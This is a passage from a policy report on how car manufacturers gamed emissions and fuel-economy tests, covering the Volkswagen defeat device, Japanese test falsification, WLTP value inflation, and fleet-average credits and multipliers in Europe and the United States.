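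They attribute the gap to four causes of similar size: differences in driving, weather and vehicle weight; equipment not covered by the test, such as air conditioning; optimised testing within the tolerances; and technology suited to the NEDC. Only the last two became more important after 2007. Tietge and colleagues cite another estimate, in which laboratory tolerances and flexibilities alone account for more than half of the gap. The studies disagree on the shares, partly because the causes interact, but both attribute the gap's growth mainly to how manufacturers responded to the test.

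The timing supports this. In Dutch fuel-card data, the gap stayed between 10 and 15 per cent from the 1990s to 2008, when it was about 12 per cent, then rose to about 40 per cent by 2014. Between 2008 and 2014, the EU adopted binding CO2 standards and several countries began taxing cars by their CO2 emissions. The gap for a given model also tended to jump when the manufacturer redesigned it, which is when engineers have the most freedom to suit a car to the test.

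The gap between laboratory and real-world fuel economy grew much less in the United States. In CleanTechnica's *ICCT* (2017), Uwe Tietge credits this to independent testing of cars already on the road. EPA also reduces laboratory fuel economy figures before printing them on labels, which makes the American gap smaller but does not explain why it grew more slowly. In 2014 Hyundai and Kia agreed to pay a $100 million penalty after EPA checks found that they had understated the road loads of about 1.2 million vehicles.

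### What counts as a defeat device

European and American law define a *defeat device* in similar terms, as part of a car's design that senses conditions such as speed or temperature and makes the emission controls less effective in situations that a driver can reasonably expect in normal use. The main exceptions are for devices needed to protect the engine from damage or accidents, devices that operate only while the engine starts, and conditions that the official test already covers.

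The definition also covers software that reduces pollution controls in cold weather, because it does not require the car to recognise a test. Many European diesels had such a "thermal window". Laboratory tests were always run between 20 and 30°C, and some cars weakened their NOx controls when the air outside was colder. Volkswagen's replacement software, for example, kept the controls fully effective only between 15 and 33°C. Manufacturers argued that this protected the engine. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the exception for engine protection covers only immediate risks of damage or accident, and cannot justify a device that would operate for most of the year.

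Defeat devices have mostly targeted NOx controls because these have drawbacks that drivers notice. Depending on the system, the controls can use extra fuel, consume a urea solution that the owner has to refill, or clog filters with soot. Reducing the controls during road driving avoids these drawbacks and can also lower CO2 emissions.

### The truck engines of 1998

The first very large case was settled in October 1998, when seven manufacturers of heavy diesel truck engines, including Caterpillar, Cummins and Volvo, reached an agreement with the US government over about 1.3 million engines. The engines' software changed the timing of fuel injection during steady motorway driving, which the official engine test barely covered. This saved fuel but produced up to three times the permitted NOx. EPA estimated the excess NOx at 1.3 million tons in 1998 alone.

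The settlement cost the companies about $1 billion, including $83.4 million in penalties, with most of the total going to the development of cleaner engines. The companies also agreed to tests outside the laboratory, for which West Virginia University developed a portable measuring system. The university's expertise later proved important in the Volkswagen case.

### Volkswagen

In 2013 the ICCT commissioned the university to measure three diesel cars on American roads. The researchers connected gas analysers in the back of each car to its exhaust pipe. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the American NOx limit of 0.043 grams per kilometre, depending on the route, and a Volkswagen Passat emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. The third car, a BMW X5, generally met the limit except on a steep rural route. Both Volkswagens had passed when the California regulator tested them in its laboratory.

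Three cars are too few to support general conclusions about diesels. But the BMW's results showed that the equipment could record low emissions and that a diesel could meet the limit on the road, which made it hard to blame the Volkswagens' results on the conditions.

Volkswagen first offered technical explanations and a recall, but the recalled cars still exceeded the limit. In September 2015, after regulators threatened to withhold approval for its 2016 models, the company admitted that it had used a defeat device. According to EPA, the software monitored steering wheel position, speed, how long the engine had been running and air pressure. In a laboratory, the speed follows a known pattern and nobody needs to steer. When the readings matched a test, the software ran the NOx controls fully, and otherwise it reduced them.

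EPA said the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted NOx on the road. Volkswagen had sold about 11 million affected cars worldwide, including about 590,000 in the United States, some of which had larger engines and exceeded the limit by less. In 2016 it agreed to spend up to $14.7 billion to buy back cars in the United States, compensate owners and reduce pollution. In 2017 it pleaded guilty to criminal charges and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties. The total cost, including cases elsewhere, has exceeded €30 billion.

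Europe had many more of the cars than the United States, and it was warned earlier. In 2011 the European Commission's research centre reported that diesels emitted far more NOx on the road than in the laboratory. But European law at the time set NOx limits only for the laboratory test, so high emissions on the road did not in themselves break the law. American regulators, by contrast, could refuse to certify the next year's models, and they had a record of large settlements.

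### False test data in Japan

Several Japanese companies falsified tests without using defeat devices. In April 2016, Mitsubishi Motors admitted to understating the road load of 625,000 *kei* cars, which made them appear more economical. A month later, Suzuki admitted that it had calculated road loads for about 2.1 million vehicles from measurements of individual parts instead of coasting the cars. Government tests later confirmed Suzuki's fuel economy figures, so the improper procedure had not inflated them.

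Later cases involved other tests. In 2022 the truck maker Hino admitted to falsifying engine emissions data. In December 2023 investigators reported 174 irregularities at the small-car maker Daihatsu, mostly in safety tests. A month later, Toyota Industries admitted to using special software to reduce variation in the power test results of some diesel engines. In June 2024 Toyota, Honda, Mazda, Suzuki and Yamaha reported further certification problems. As with the 280 PS figures, the companies supplied the data about their own products. A better test cycle would not have prevented most of the violations, but independent tests of cars bought from dealers might have exposed some.

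### Court rulings in 2025

Courts were still handling these cases a decade after Volkswagen's admission. In March 2025 Hino pleaded guilty in a US court, as part of settlements worth more than $1.6 billion. In May a German court convicted four former Volkswagen managers and engineers of fraud and sentenced two of them to prison.

In August 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a manufacturer cannot escape liability to buyers merely because an authority approved the car or the device. It also allowed German courts to limit compensation to 15 per cent of the purchase price, as long as the amount is adequate. Type approval relies largely on what manufacturers disclose, so if approval protected them from claims, they would have a stronger reason to disclose as little as possible.

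### On-road tests and conformity factors

The EU introduced "real driving emissions" tests in a series of regulations from 2016, listed in the recitals of a 2018 regulation on EUR-Lex. A car carries a portable emissions measurement system for 90 to 120 minutes in ordinary traffic, covering roughly equal distances in town, on rural roads and on motorways. The manufacturer knows these requirements but not the exact speeds, so software has no fixed speed pattern to recognise.

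Portable instruments are less accurate than laboratory ones, so the rules multiply the laboratory limit by a *conformity factor*. The NOx limit for diesel cars is 80 milligrams per kilometre. The factor was 2.1 for new models from September 2017, which allowed 168 milligrams on the road. It fell to 1.43 in 2020, allowing 114 milligrams, and later to 1.1, allowing 88.

The initial conformity factor of 2.1 was much larger than measurement error required and mainly gave manufacturers time to adapt. Paris, Brussels and Madrid challenged it, arguing that the Commission had weakened a limit that only legislators could change. They won in 2018, but a higher court overturned the judgment in 2022 because the cities had no standing to sue. The factor was still an improvement, since many earlier diesels had emitted several times the limit on the road.

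These tests limit NOx and the number of soot particles, but not CO2. An on-road CO2 limit would be harder to apply, because a car's CO2 emissions depend heavily on speed, hills and load even when everything works properly. For CO2, Europe has instead changed the laboratory test and added checks on cars after sale.

### In-service checks and fuel meters

The Worldwide Harmonised Light Vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP) replaced the NEDC between 2017 and 2020. It is longer and faster and corrects for some of the old allowances, including the state of the battery. National authorities must also test cars already in use to verify their official CO2 values. This can catch a manufacturer that used a specially prepared test car or an unrealistic road load. But a production car designed to do well on the cycle would pass, because the authority repeats the same cycle.

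Fuel meters do not rely on a laboratory test cycle. Since 2021, every new car in the EU with a combustion engine has had to record the fuel it burns and the distance it travels over its lifetime. The manufacturer collects these totals wirelessly or when the car is serviced, and inspectors have also collected them since 2023, unless the owner objects. The totals give the car's average fuel consumption on the road, and so its CO2 emissions. A manufacturer could still falsify the readings, but drivers can check them against their fuel receipts.

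The European Commission's *Commission report under Article 12(3) of Regulation (EU) 2019/631* (2024) used the first data, from cars registered in 2021. Petrol cars emitted 23.7 per cent more than their official values and diesels 18.1 per cent more. The combined gap was 21.2 per cent, about half the gap under the NEDC. However, the cleaned dataset covered only 7.2 per cent of that year's cars. Two manufacturers accounted for over 40 per cent of the cars in it, and its petrol and diesel cars were about 7 per cent heavier than average.

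### Is the gap growing again?

ICCT researchers have estimated the trend for conventional cars, among which they count hybrids without a plug, in two papers titled *On the way to ‘real-world’ CO2 values?* Dornoff, Valverde Morales and Tietge (2024) used fuel records that German drivers had entered on a website. Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff (2026) updated these and added meter data for cars registered from 2021 to 2023.

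| Road data | Earliest gap under the WLTP | Latest gap |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers' records, Dornoff and colleagues | 7.7% (2018) | 14.1% (2022) |
| Drivers' records, Díaz and colleagues | about 8% (2018) | about 12% (2023 and 2024) |
| Fuel meters, European Commission | 21.2% (2021) | no later figure |
| Fuel meters, Díaz and colleagues | 17.7% (2021) | 19.2% (2023) |

The rows are not comparable. Díaz and colleagues assume 2 to 3 per cent less CO2 per litre of fuel than Dornoff and colleagues did, which alone would reduce a gap of 14.1 per cent to 11 or 12 per cent. Both report a gap of about 8 per cent for 2018, so other changes in method must also matter. The gap is larger in the meter data than in the drivers' records, probably because the meter data include company cars, which people tend to drive faster. The two sets of meter data, at 21.2 and then 19.2 per cent, do not show that the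 gap fell, because the later set covers many more cars.

The gap grew within each ICCT series, and most of the large makes with enough data showed an increase. In the meter data, it grew by about 0.75 percentage points a year, compared with an average of almost 2 points a year under the NEDC. The 2023 figure is the least reliable because the data cover only 13 per cent of that year's conventional cars. Without weighting to match actual sales, the figure would be above 22 per cent. The drivers' records suggest that the gap stopped growing in 2024. The gap probably grew slowly until 2023, but there is too little evidence yet to say whether that growth has ended.

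A better answer should be available soon. The European Environment Agency has published meter data on 9.9 million cars and vans registered between 2021 and 2024. *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim*, by the campaign group Transport & Environment, uses these data to report that conventional cars registered in 2024 emitted 169 grams per kilometre on the road. Its figures for the previous year imply about 166 grams. Road emissions therefore rose slightly, but we cannot tell how the gap changed without the matching official average.

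Díaz and colleagues also estimate that, excluding zero-emission cars, official emissions fell by 16 per cent between 2018 and 2023 while road emissions fell by only 1 per cent. This comparison makes conventional cars look worse than they are. It includes plug-in hybrids, whose road emissions in 2023 were about five times their official values. The road data also come from drivers' records before 2021 and from fuel meters afterwards, and because the meters show higher emissions, the change hides some of the decline in road emissions.

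The gap also varies widely between manufacturers. Across the three years it averaged 9 per cent for Toyota and 26 per cent for Renault. At those averages, two cars with the same official figure of 120 grams would emit 131 and 151 grams on the road but incur the same CO2 tax. Some of the difference may come from who buys the cars and how those buyers drive.

### Using the meters to correct the official figure

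EU law requires the Commission to assess by the end of 2026 whether it could use meter data to adjust manufacturers' CO2 results from 2030. Díaz and colleagues want the adjustments to start in 2027. If a manufacturer's real-world emissions were 18 per cent above its official average in the base year and 21 per cent above it later, multiplying the later official average by 1.21 ÷ 1.18 would raise an average of 100 grams per kilometre to 102.5. At the EU's penalty of €95 per gram, a manufacturer that had just met its target would pay about €240 per car.

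Manufacturers can reasonably object that they do not control how their customers drive. A correction based on changes in the gap largely meets this objection, because a company whose customers have always driven fast would pay nothing extra unless its gap grew. The correction could still penalise a company that started selling more cars to business fleets. It would also leave the original 18 per cent gap uncorrected, so manufacturers that had optimised most before the base year would keep their advantage.

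## Europe's change of test from NEDC to WLTP

When Europe replaced the NEDC with the WLTP, manufacturers already had a legal target of 95 grams of CO2 per kilometre for 2020, based on the old test. The WLTP is more demanding, so the same car gets a higher CO2 figure. If the increase is 21 per cent, a car that emits 95 grams in the WLTP would emit about 79 in the NEDC. Keeping the target at 95 would therefore have made it much stricter. Oeko-Institut's *CO2 emission standards for cars and vans* explains that legislators had ruled this out in 2014 by requiring "comparable stringency" under the new test.

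Officials converted the target by comparing the two tests' results for cars registered in 2020:

WLTP target = NEDC target × average WLTP value in 2020 ÷ average NEDC value in 2020

For a manufacturer whose 2020 cars averaged 121 grams in the WLTP and 100 in the NEDC, a 95 gram target became 115 grams.

This formula gave manufacturers a reason to report high WLTP values and low NEDC values for 2020. Only the NEDC values counted towards that year's target, so a high WLTP value brought no penalty. A high WLTP value could benefit a manufacturer for years, because the targets from 2025 are percentage cuts from the converted target. The Commission had proposed percentages because nobody yet knew how high WLTP emissions would be.

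### Simulating the old test

The Commission developed CO2MPAS, a program that estimates a car's NEDC emissions from its WLTP test, because running every model through both tests would have been expensive and a manufacturer could have tuned a car for one test and not the other. Dornoff, Tietge and Mock (2020) describe how researchers built it. A university laboratory in Thessaloniki and its partners put 20 cars through both tests in 2014. The researchers used commercial software to extend the results to 150–200 operating conditions per car, built CO2MPAS from these simulations, and calibrated and checked it with 48 more cars. The program did not cover hybrids, which still needed both tests.

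For a conventional car, the procedure had five steps:

1. The manufacturer declared a WLTP value and an NEDC value.
2. A supervised laboratory test measured the car's WLTP emissions. The declared WLTP value could not be lower than the measured one.
3. CO2MPAS used the measured WLTP results, along with data on the car's weight, engine and gearbox, to simulate the NEDC.
4. If the simulated value was no more than 4 per cent above the declared NEDC value, the declared value became official. Otherwise the manufacturer could accept the simulated value or ask for a physical NEDC test, which had the same 4 per cent tolerance.
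5. The program selected about 10 per cent of model families at random for a physical NEDC test.

The random tests could be costly for a manufacturer that understated its NEDC emissions. Suppose one family had a declared value of 100 grams and a measured value of 106, a deviation of 6 per cent, while a second family with twice the sales had a deviation of 3 per cent. Because one deviation exceeded the 4 per cent threshold, the manufacturer's NEDC average would rise by the sales-weighted mean of the two deviations, which in this case is 4 per cent. An average of 95 grams would become 98.8. If the manufacturer's target were 95 grams, it would owe about €360 per car at the EU's penalty of €95 per gram.

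The Commission and the member states deliberately kept one allowance of the old test by having CO2MPAS assume a fully charged battery at the start. Dornoff, Tietge and Mock object that this gave full credit for a gaming practice. But the assumption follows from the aim of comparable stringency, because manufacturers had relied on the allowance when working towards the 95-gram target. Removing it would have raised their 2020 results and lowered their converted targets.

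### How a manufacturer could raise the ratio

Officials intended the 4 per cent tolerance to cover errors in the simulation. But repeated NEDC tests of the same car agree to within about 1 per cent, and manufacturers test their cars during development. They could therefore learn a car's true NEDC value and declare almost 4 per cent less with little risk.

The declared WLTP value had no upper limit. A limit is normally unnecessary because a high official figure makes a car harder to sell and often increases the tax on it. In 2020, however, many buyers still saw NEDC figures in advertisements. CO2MPAS also simulated the NEDC value from the measured WLTP value, so a manufacturer could raise the declared WLTP value without raising the NEDC one.

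The effects add up. Take a car that emits 120 grams in the WLTP and 104 in the simulated NEDC:

| | WLTP value | NEDC value | Ratio | 95 g target becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both values reported accurately | 120 g | 104 g | 1.154 | 109.6 g |
| NEDC value declared at the edge of the tolerance | 120 g | 100 g | 1.200 | 114.0 g |
| WLTP value also declared 5% too high | 126 g | 100 g | 1.260 | 119.7 g |

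Another method relied on the grouping of similar cars into families. Manufacturers usually test the versions in a family that need the most and the least energy to drive the cycle, and calculate the values for the others by interpolation. They could instead test only the version that needs the most energy and apply its results to the whole family. This raises both values, but it raises the WLTP value more, because the WLTP counts the weight of optional equipment and the NEDC does not. Oeko-Institut adds that manufacturers could run special promotions in 2020 on models with a high ratio of WLTP to NEDC values.

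### The Commission's findings in 2018

In July 2018 the Commission said that manufacturers were already inflating their WLTP values. According to *EU carmakers 'inflating' emissions to skew carbon targets* (Müller, 2018), the Commission's researchers had found that declared values were on average 4.5 per cent higher than measured ones, and up to 13 per cent higher for some models.

The researchers also found signs that manufacturers had raised the measurements themselves. Auto Express reports that this finding came from 114 sets of test data. Dornoff, Tietge and Mock describe the detailed results for two cars. The tests began with a discharged battery, so the engine burned extra fuel to charge it. The stop-start system was off, and the engine ran faster than the gearshift rules intended. The Commission estimated that these measures added about 5 per cent to the cars' WLTP emissions. A third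 car changed gear differently in the two tests. This evidence is thinner than that on declared values, and the Commission spoke only of "some evidence".

A manufacturer could combine the two methods. In an example from Transport & Environment's *Documents reveal*, a manufacturer manipulates the test so that a car that should emit 100 grams measures 105, and then declares about 110. The Commission warned that an inflated starting point would "de facto reduce the level of ambition" of the 2025 and 2030 targets, as Transport & Environment quotes it. Transport & Environment's *European Commission finds evidence of car industry manipulating WLTP tests* reports that the industry and climate commissioners sent this warning in a paper to the Austrian presidency of the EU and to leading members of the European Parliament's environment committee.

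Transport & Environment's *Ending the cheating and collusion* estimates that inflating WLTP results by 10 grams would eliminate more than half of the fuel savings from the 2025 target, which requires a 15 per cent cut. A 15 per cent cut from 110 grams is 16.5 grams. Starting from 120 grams instead would raise the target by 8.5 grams, just over half of that cut.

### The manufacturers' denial

Manufacturers rejected the accusation. The German industry association VDA said that reporting higher emissions "would be counterproductive". Volkswagen said that independent institutions carried out the tests under neutral supervision, and that it could rule out any artificial increase in its measured WLTP values. PSA, the maker of Peugeot and Citroën, said there was "no cheating" at the group.

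The VDA's argument holds in an ordinary year, when high values count against a manufacturer's target, but it does not hold for WLTP values in 2020. Volkswagen's statement covered only measured values, so it did not address the Commission's main finding, which was about declared values. The Commission named no companies, so outsiders could not check any manufacturer's denial against its findings.

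Transport & Environment went further than the Commission and alleged collusion. It argued that no company would report higher emissions alone, because customers would pay more tax on its cars. Oeko-Institut had given a simpler explanation, that each company had its own reason to inflate its declared values, because if it reported accurately it would get a stricter target than its rivals and have to spend more to meet it. High declared values therefore don't by themselves show that companies colluded.

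### Closing the loopholes

The Commission changed the procedure in December 2018 through *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2018/2043*, which requires manufacturers to correct every WLTP result used in the conversion for changes in battery charge. Equipment that affects CO2 emissions and is meant to work during the test, such as a stop-start system, has to operate in both the NEDC and WLTP tests. Automatic cars must use the same driving mode in both, and the regulation allows less freedom over when to change gear in manual cars. If an approval authority could not confirm that an older model sold in 2020 had met these conditions, the manufacturer had to test it again.

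The regulation also required manufacturers to report both the measured and the declared WLTP values for every new car registered in 2020. The Commission could exclude families for which manufacturers had tested only the most demanding version if the number of such families grew.

Legislators then based the targets from 2025 on measured values. For 2021–24 they kept declared values, because that calculation was already in law when the Commission reported the problem. This reason is only partly convincing, since the 2019 regulation that introduced the new targets replaced the older law and could have changed the formula. But manufacturers had been planning for 2021 under the existing rules. Dornoff, Tietge and Mock proposed a compromise that would lower the target of any manufacturer that had intentionally inflated its ratio. The Commission would have had to prove intent, which is difficult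 when companies also have innocent reasons to declare high values.

### Results for 11.4 million cars

Researchers could use the reported values to measure over-declaration across almost the whole market. In *2025 and 2030 CO2 emission targets for Light Duty Vehicles* (2023), Suarez, Komnos and colleagues at the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's scientific service, analysed 11,382,143 cars registered in 2020. Excluding electric cars, declared WLTP values were on average 4.8 per cent higher than measured ones. The average ratio of WLTP to NEDC emissions was 1.211 with declared values and 1.157 with measured ones.

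| | Declared values | Measured values |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio of WLTP to NEDC | 1.211 | 1.157 |
| 95 g target converted | 115.0 g | 109.9 g |
| After a 15% cut (2025) | 97.8 g | 93.4 g |
| After a 55% cut (2030) | 51.8 g | 49.5 g |

Declared values would thus have loosened the 2025 target by more than 4 grams. The official 2025 target is 93.6 grams, based on a converted target of 110.1 grams, because the law averages the ratios of manufacturer groups, weighted by their 2021 registrations. The European Commission adopted the target in *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2023/1623* (2023).

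The data cover 97.6 per cent of the relevant cars, but only 17 per cent of Jaguar Land Rover's cars remained after cleaning. Suarez and colleagues tried a range of plausible ratios for that company, and the converted target changed by only about 0.04 grams. They also removed 74,841 cars whose measured value was above the declared one, which the rules forbid. A third of these came from two Mitsubishi families, and the values for one of those families were probably a reporting error for a plug-in hybrid.

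The study found little sign that manufacturers had inflated the ratio by testing only the most demanding version of a vehicle family. Manufacturers that tested only that version mostly had low ratios.

The formula now uses measured values in the numerator, but it still divides by declared NEDC values, which could be up to 4 per cent too low. If they were 2 per cent too low on average, the 2025 target is almost 2 grams looser than it should be.

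### Innocent reasons for declaring high values

The rules require some over-declaration. A manufacturer that tests a car once has to declare at least 1 per cent more than the measured value, and one that tests it twice has to add 0.5 per cent. It may declare the measured average only after three tests. Renault Trucks declared exactly the measured values for 4,687 vans, which suggests that it had tested each family three times.

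Manufacturers also want a margin because cars vary and authorities later test cars from the production line. If a typical car measures 120 grams and the manufacturer declares 120, about half of the cars produced will exceed the declared value.

These reasons probably do not explain the whole 4.8 per cent. Hyundai and Kia averaged less than 2 per cent under the same rules and checks. Ford's main European company and Seat averaged more than 6 per cent, and some Fiat, Seat and Jaguar Land Rover cars had declared values more than 15 per cent above their measured values. Perhaps those companies were more cautious or had more variable production, but the conversion formula also rewarded such large margins.

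Average over-declaration had been 4.5 per cent in 2018, so the Commission's public warning did not noticeably reduce it. But many cars sold in 2020 had been type-approved earlier and kept their old values. A drop in over-declaration after 2020, when high values began to count against manufacturers, would be better evidence of gaming. However, manufacturers had to report measured values in this way only for cars registered in 2020.

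### Which baseline is fairer

The choice between declared and measured values also affects honest manufacturers, because officials judge compliance by declared values. The effect depends on whether a manufacturer keeps its margin. For one whose cars measured 110 grams on average in 2020, with a margin of 4.8 per cent, a 15 per cent cut in the baseline requires these real cuts:

| Baseline | Manufacturer keeps its 4.8% margin | Manufacturer drops its margin |
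|---|---|---|
| Declared values | 15.0% | 10.9% |
| Measured values | 18.9% | 15.0% |

A declared baseline is accurate if the margin was legitimate and continues, but it rewards a company that inflated its values for 2020 and then stopped. Using a measured baseline removes that reward, but makes the target harder for a company that keeps a margin for good reasons. Because at least part of the margin is compulsory after one or two tests, the 2025 rule is somewhat stricter than a plain 15 per cent cut.

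A margin has since become more useful, because authorities now check the CO2 values of cars in use. In April 2026 Sweden's transport authority concluded that the values for one family of a manufacturer's cars deviated by 6 grams from their certificates. The Commission applied the difference to all cars in that family first registered in 2024, according to its *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/1907* (2026).

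For 2021–24, the declared baseline gave a company that dropped an average margin an advantage of up to about 5 grams per car, or €480 per car at the EU's penalty rate. Some companies did not need this advantage to meet their targets. The Commission penalised only four car manufacturers for 2021 and two for 2024, but growing sales of electric cars also made the targets easier to meet.

### Targets for individual manufacturers

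The 95 gram target was an average for the whole EU market. Each manufacturer's own NEDC target for 2020 depended on the average weight of its cars, M, in kilograms:

NEDC target = 95 + 0.0333 × (M − 1,379.88)

A manufacturer whose cars averaged 1,480 kilograms had a target of 98.3 grams under the NEDC. Multiplying this by a declared ratio of 1.21 gave a WLTP target of 119.0 grams. For each year from 2021 to 2024, officials then adjusted the target for changes in the average weight of the manufacturer's cars relative to a reference weight. If the average rose to 1,510 kilograms in 2022, when the reference weight was also higher, at 1,398.5 kilograms, the target became 119.4 grams.

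In these years each manufacturer, or pooled group of manufacturers, used its own ratio and kept the whole benefit of inflating it. From 2025 the ratios go into one average for the whole market, so manufacturers share the benefit. Volkswagen's group had about a quarter of the registrations used for the average. If it had raised its measured WLTP results by 5 per cent, its own converted figure would have risen by about 5.4 grams, but the 2025 target for the whole market would have risen by only 1.2 grams.

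Even with measured values, the ratios ranged from 1.10 for Mercedes-Benz to 1.21 for Ford. These differences are not evidence of gaming, because the Joint Research Centre (2017) had predicted ratios between 1.1 and 1.4 before the conversion year, with higher ratios for conventional cars that had low NEDC emissions. A single ratio for all manufacturers in 2021–24 would have reduced the incentive to inflate, but it would also have made the change of test harder on some manufacturers than on others.

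The 2025 formula reversed the effect of weight. The JRC fitted a line to the weights and emissions of all new cars registered in 2021, and the line sloped downwards because many of the heaviest cars were electric or plug-in hybrid. The 2025 target therefore falls by 1.4 grams for every extra 100 kilograms of average weight. Unlike the Japanese weight classes or Europe's earlier formula, it does not reward manufacturers for making cars heavier.

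## Credits, multipliers and assumed electric driving in fleet averages

Europe's CO2 target applies to the average emissions of a manufacturer's new cars. An electric car counts as zero because the rules exclude power station emissions. If a company sells nine petrol cars that each emit 120 grams per kilometre and one electric car, its average is 108 grams per kilometre.

American fuel economy rules, like Japan's Top Runner standards, average the fuel burned per mile, so a fleet of nine cars at 30 mpg and one at 60 mpg averages 31.6 mpg.

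Legislators in the United States and Europe have added credits, multipliers and assumptions about electric driving to fleet averages, mostly to reward technology that the official test misses or that is too expensive to sell widely at first.

### Super-credits

A *super-credit* counts one low-emission car as more than one. If the electric car in the example counts twice, the company divides the same 1,080 grams by 11 instead of 10, and its average falls from 108 to 98.2 grams.

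The EU used a multiplier of 2 in 2020, 1.67 in 2021 and 1.33 in 2022 for cars officially emitting less than 50 grams. It capped each manufacturer's total benefit over the three years at 7.5 grams. The company in the example would have used up its allowance in 2020, with an average of 100.5 grams, leaving no super-credits for the next two years.

A multiplier reduces the number of electric cars a company has to sell to meet its target. Suppose its petrol cars emit 120 grams and its target is 95. Without super-credits, 21 per cent of its sales must be electric. With double counting, it needs only 12 per cent, or 15 per cent with the 7.5 gram limit. Supporters argue that new technology needs this extra help while factories are small and buyers are wary. The multiplier helps electric cars if it leads a company to sell them instead of improving its petrol cars, or if legislators set a stricter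 target in return, but otherwise it mainly makes the target easier to meet.

The effect of a fixed multiplier also grows as the technology spreads. A multiplier of 1.4 lowers a company's official average by 4 per cent when a tenth of its cars are electric, and by 17 per cent when half are. Help for an early market should shrink as the technology spreads, so the EU's falling multipliers and overall limit were sensible, whether or not multipliers were a good idea in the first place.

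### Savings outside the test

Efficient headlights save fuel at night, but an emissions test doesn't measure that saving if the lights are off. The United States calls credits for such savings *off-cycle credits*, and the EU calls the technologies *eco-innovations*.

An American manufacturer could earn off-cycle credits by choosing a technology from a menu with fixed values, running additional official tests, or applying with its own data and method. The EU requires an application and independent verification of the savings, and it limits each manufacturer's total. The limit was 7 grams per kilometre until 2024, is now 6, and falls to 4 in 2030.

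The American menu was worth up to 10 grams per mile, averaged over a manufacturer's vehicles, and EPA raised the limit to 15 grams for the 2023 to 2026 model years. According to EPA's *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026), the agency converts credits for efficient air conditioning into tonnes by assuming that a car travels 195,264 miles in its lifetime and a light truck 225,865. At those distances, the 10-gram limit would allow credits of at most roughly 30 million tonnes of CO2 per model year across a market of 14 million vehicles. The actual total was lower because not every manufacturer reached the limit.

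It is hard to tell how much of this saving was real. The regulation requires a "measurable, demonstrable, and verifiable" reduction on the road, but a manufacturer that uses the menu gets the listed value without measuring anything. A car with a stop-start system, for example, earns a credit of up to about 2.5 grams per mile, even though many drivers switch the system off. That is less than 1 per cent of emissions for a car that emits 300 grams per mile. Fuel use varies much more than that between drivers, so ordinary fuel records would not show whether the saving occurred. A researcher would need to compare otherwise identical cars with and without the technology.

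The air conditioning credits have a better safeguard, because the manufacturer must test the best-selling version of each vehicle platform that uses the system. But from the 2027 model year, the regulation closes the two routes to off-cycle credits that required evidence, while keeping the menu until 2032. It also stops giving off-cycle credits to zero-emission cars from 2027.

The end of off-cycle credits announced in EPA's press release *President Trump and Administrator Zeldin Deliver Single Largest Deregulatory Action* (2026) applies only to greenhouse gas rules. EPA's regulation still lets manufacturers use the off-cycle menu for fuel economy, where a credit of 10 grams per mile raises a 30 mpg car to about 31 mpg.

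### Flexible-fuel cars that ran on petrol

A flexible-fuel car can run on petrol or on E85, a blend of up to 85 per cent ethanol. Under the Alternative Motor Fuels Act of 1988, American regulators assumed that these cars ran on E85 for half their miles, and counted each gallon of E85 as 0.15 gallons of petrol.

A car that gets 20 mpg on petrol and 15 mpg on E85 has an official E85 rating of 100 mpg, which is 15 divided by 0.15. Averaging the two fuels equally gives 1 ÷ (0.5 ÷ 20 + 0.5 ÷ 100), or 33.3 mpg.

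The factor of 0.15 makes some sense if the aim is to save oil, since only about 15 per cent of the blend is petrol. The assumption about driving was much less realistic, because few filling stations sold E85 and most owners used petrol. If a driver used E85 for 1 per cent of miles, the same formula would give 20.2 mpg. Congress limited the gain in a manufacturer's average to 1.2 mpg and then phased it out between 2015 and 2019.

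In *Using Loopholes to Reveal the Marginal Cost of Regulation* (2011), the economists Soren Anderson and James Sallee used this loophole to estimate the cost of the fuel economy standards. They start from the point that a company will choose the cheaper way to comply. If it uses the loophole without reaching the limit, it should keep doing so until one more official mpg costs the same through the loophole as through real improvements. Researchers can then observe the cost of the loophole and use it to estimate the cost of better engineering, which they usually can't observe directly.

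In the example, a manufacturer must make 12 per cent of its cars flexible-fuel to raise its fleet's official average from 20 to 21 mpg. If the equipment costs $150 a car, the average cost is $18 per car across the fleet. Anderson and Sallee estimated that tightening the standard by 1 mpg would have cost manufacturers $9 to $27 per vehicle. The method does not work for a company that has reached the limit, because its next real improvement could cost much more. For the others, the result suggests that the standards were cheap to meet and that the credit saved them little money while letting them sell less efficient cars.

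### How many miles per gallon does an electric car get?

An electric car burns no petrol, so the Department of Energy (DOE) has to choose a conversion factor, the *petroleum equivalency factor*, in watt-hours per gallon. A gallon of petrol contains about 33,700 watt-hours of energy. In a 2000 rule, DOE reduced this to 12,307 to account for losses in power stations, power lines and oil refining. It then divided by 0.15, the number Congress had used for alternative fuels, to get 82,049. The 0.15 is roughly the share of petrol in E85, but electricity contains no petrol, so here it served purely as an incentive.

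Suppose an electric car uses 250 watt-hours per mile and all the company's other cars get 30 mpg:

| Factor (watt-hours per gallon) | Electric car's rating | Fleet average, 10% electric | Fleet average, 50% electric |
|---|---|---|---|
| 82,049 (2000 rule) | 328 mpg | 33.0 mpg | 55.0 mpg |
| 28,996 (end of the 2024 schedule) | 116 mpg | 32.4 mpg | 47.7 mpg |
| 12,307 (2000 rule without the 0.15) | 49 mpg | 31.2 mpg | 37.3 mpg |

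The 328 mpg rating made little difference while electric cars were rare. The average is based on gallons used, so even an infinite rating would raise the first fleet only to 33.3 mpg. The inflated factor matters much more once half the cars are electric.

DOE proposed dropping the 0.15, which it calls the *fuel content factor*, but its 2024 final rule phased it out instead. DOE argued that the phase-out would encourage production of electric cars in the near term, according to a Reuters report by Stempel. Thirteen states led by Iowa, along with a business group, challenged the rule, arguing that overstating the efficiency of electric cars lets manufacturers sell less efficient petrol cars and so increases greenhouse gas emissions. Legal Planet's *Red States and the American Free Enterprise Chamber of Commerce* (2025), by a former official who had worked on the factor, notes that this argument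 was unexpected from these opponents. The judges accepted it as part of the states' standing to sue, according to Climate Litigation Database's *Iowa v. Wright*.

The Eighth Circuit struck down the 2024 rule on 5 September 2025. In the opinion, Benton (2025) writes that the factor "artificially inflates" the fuel economy of electric cars, and the court held that DOE had no power to use it. But the decision revived the 2000 rule, in which the same factor had no end date. E&E News' *Court tosses out Biden-era fuel economy formula for electric vehicles* calls this effect strange.

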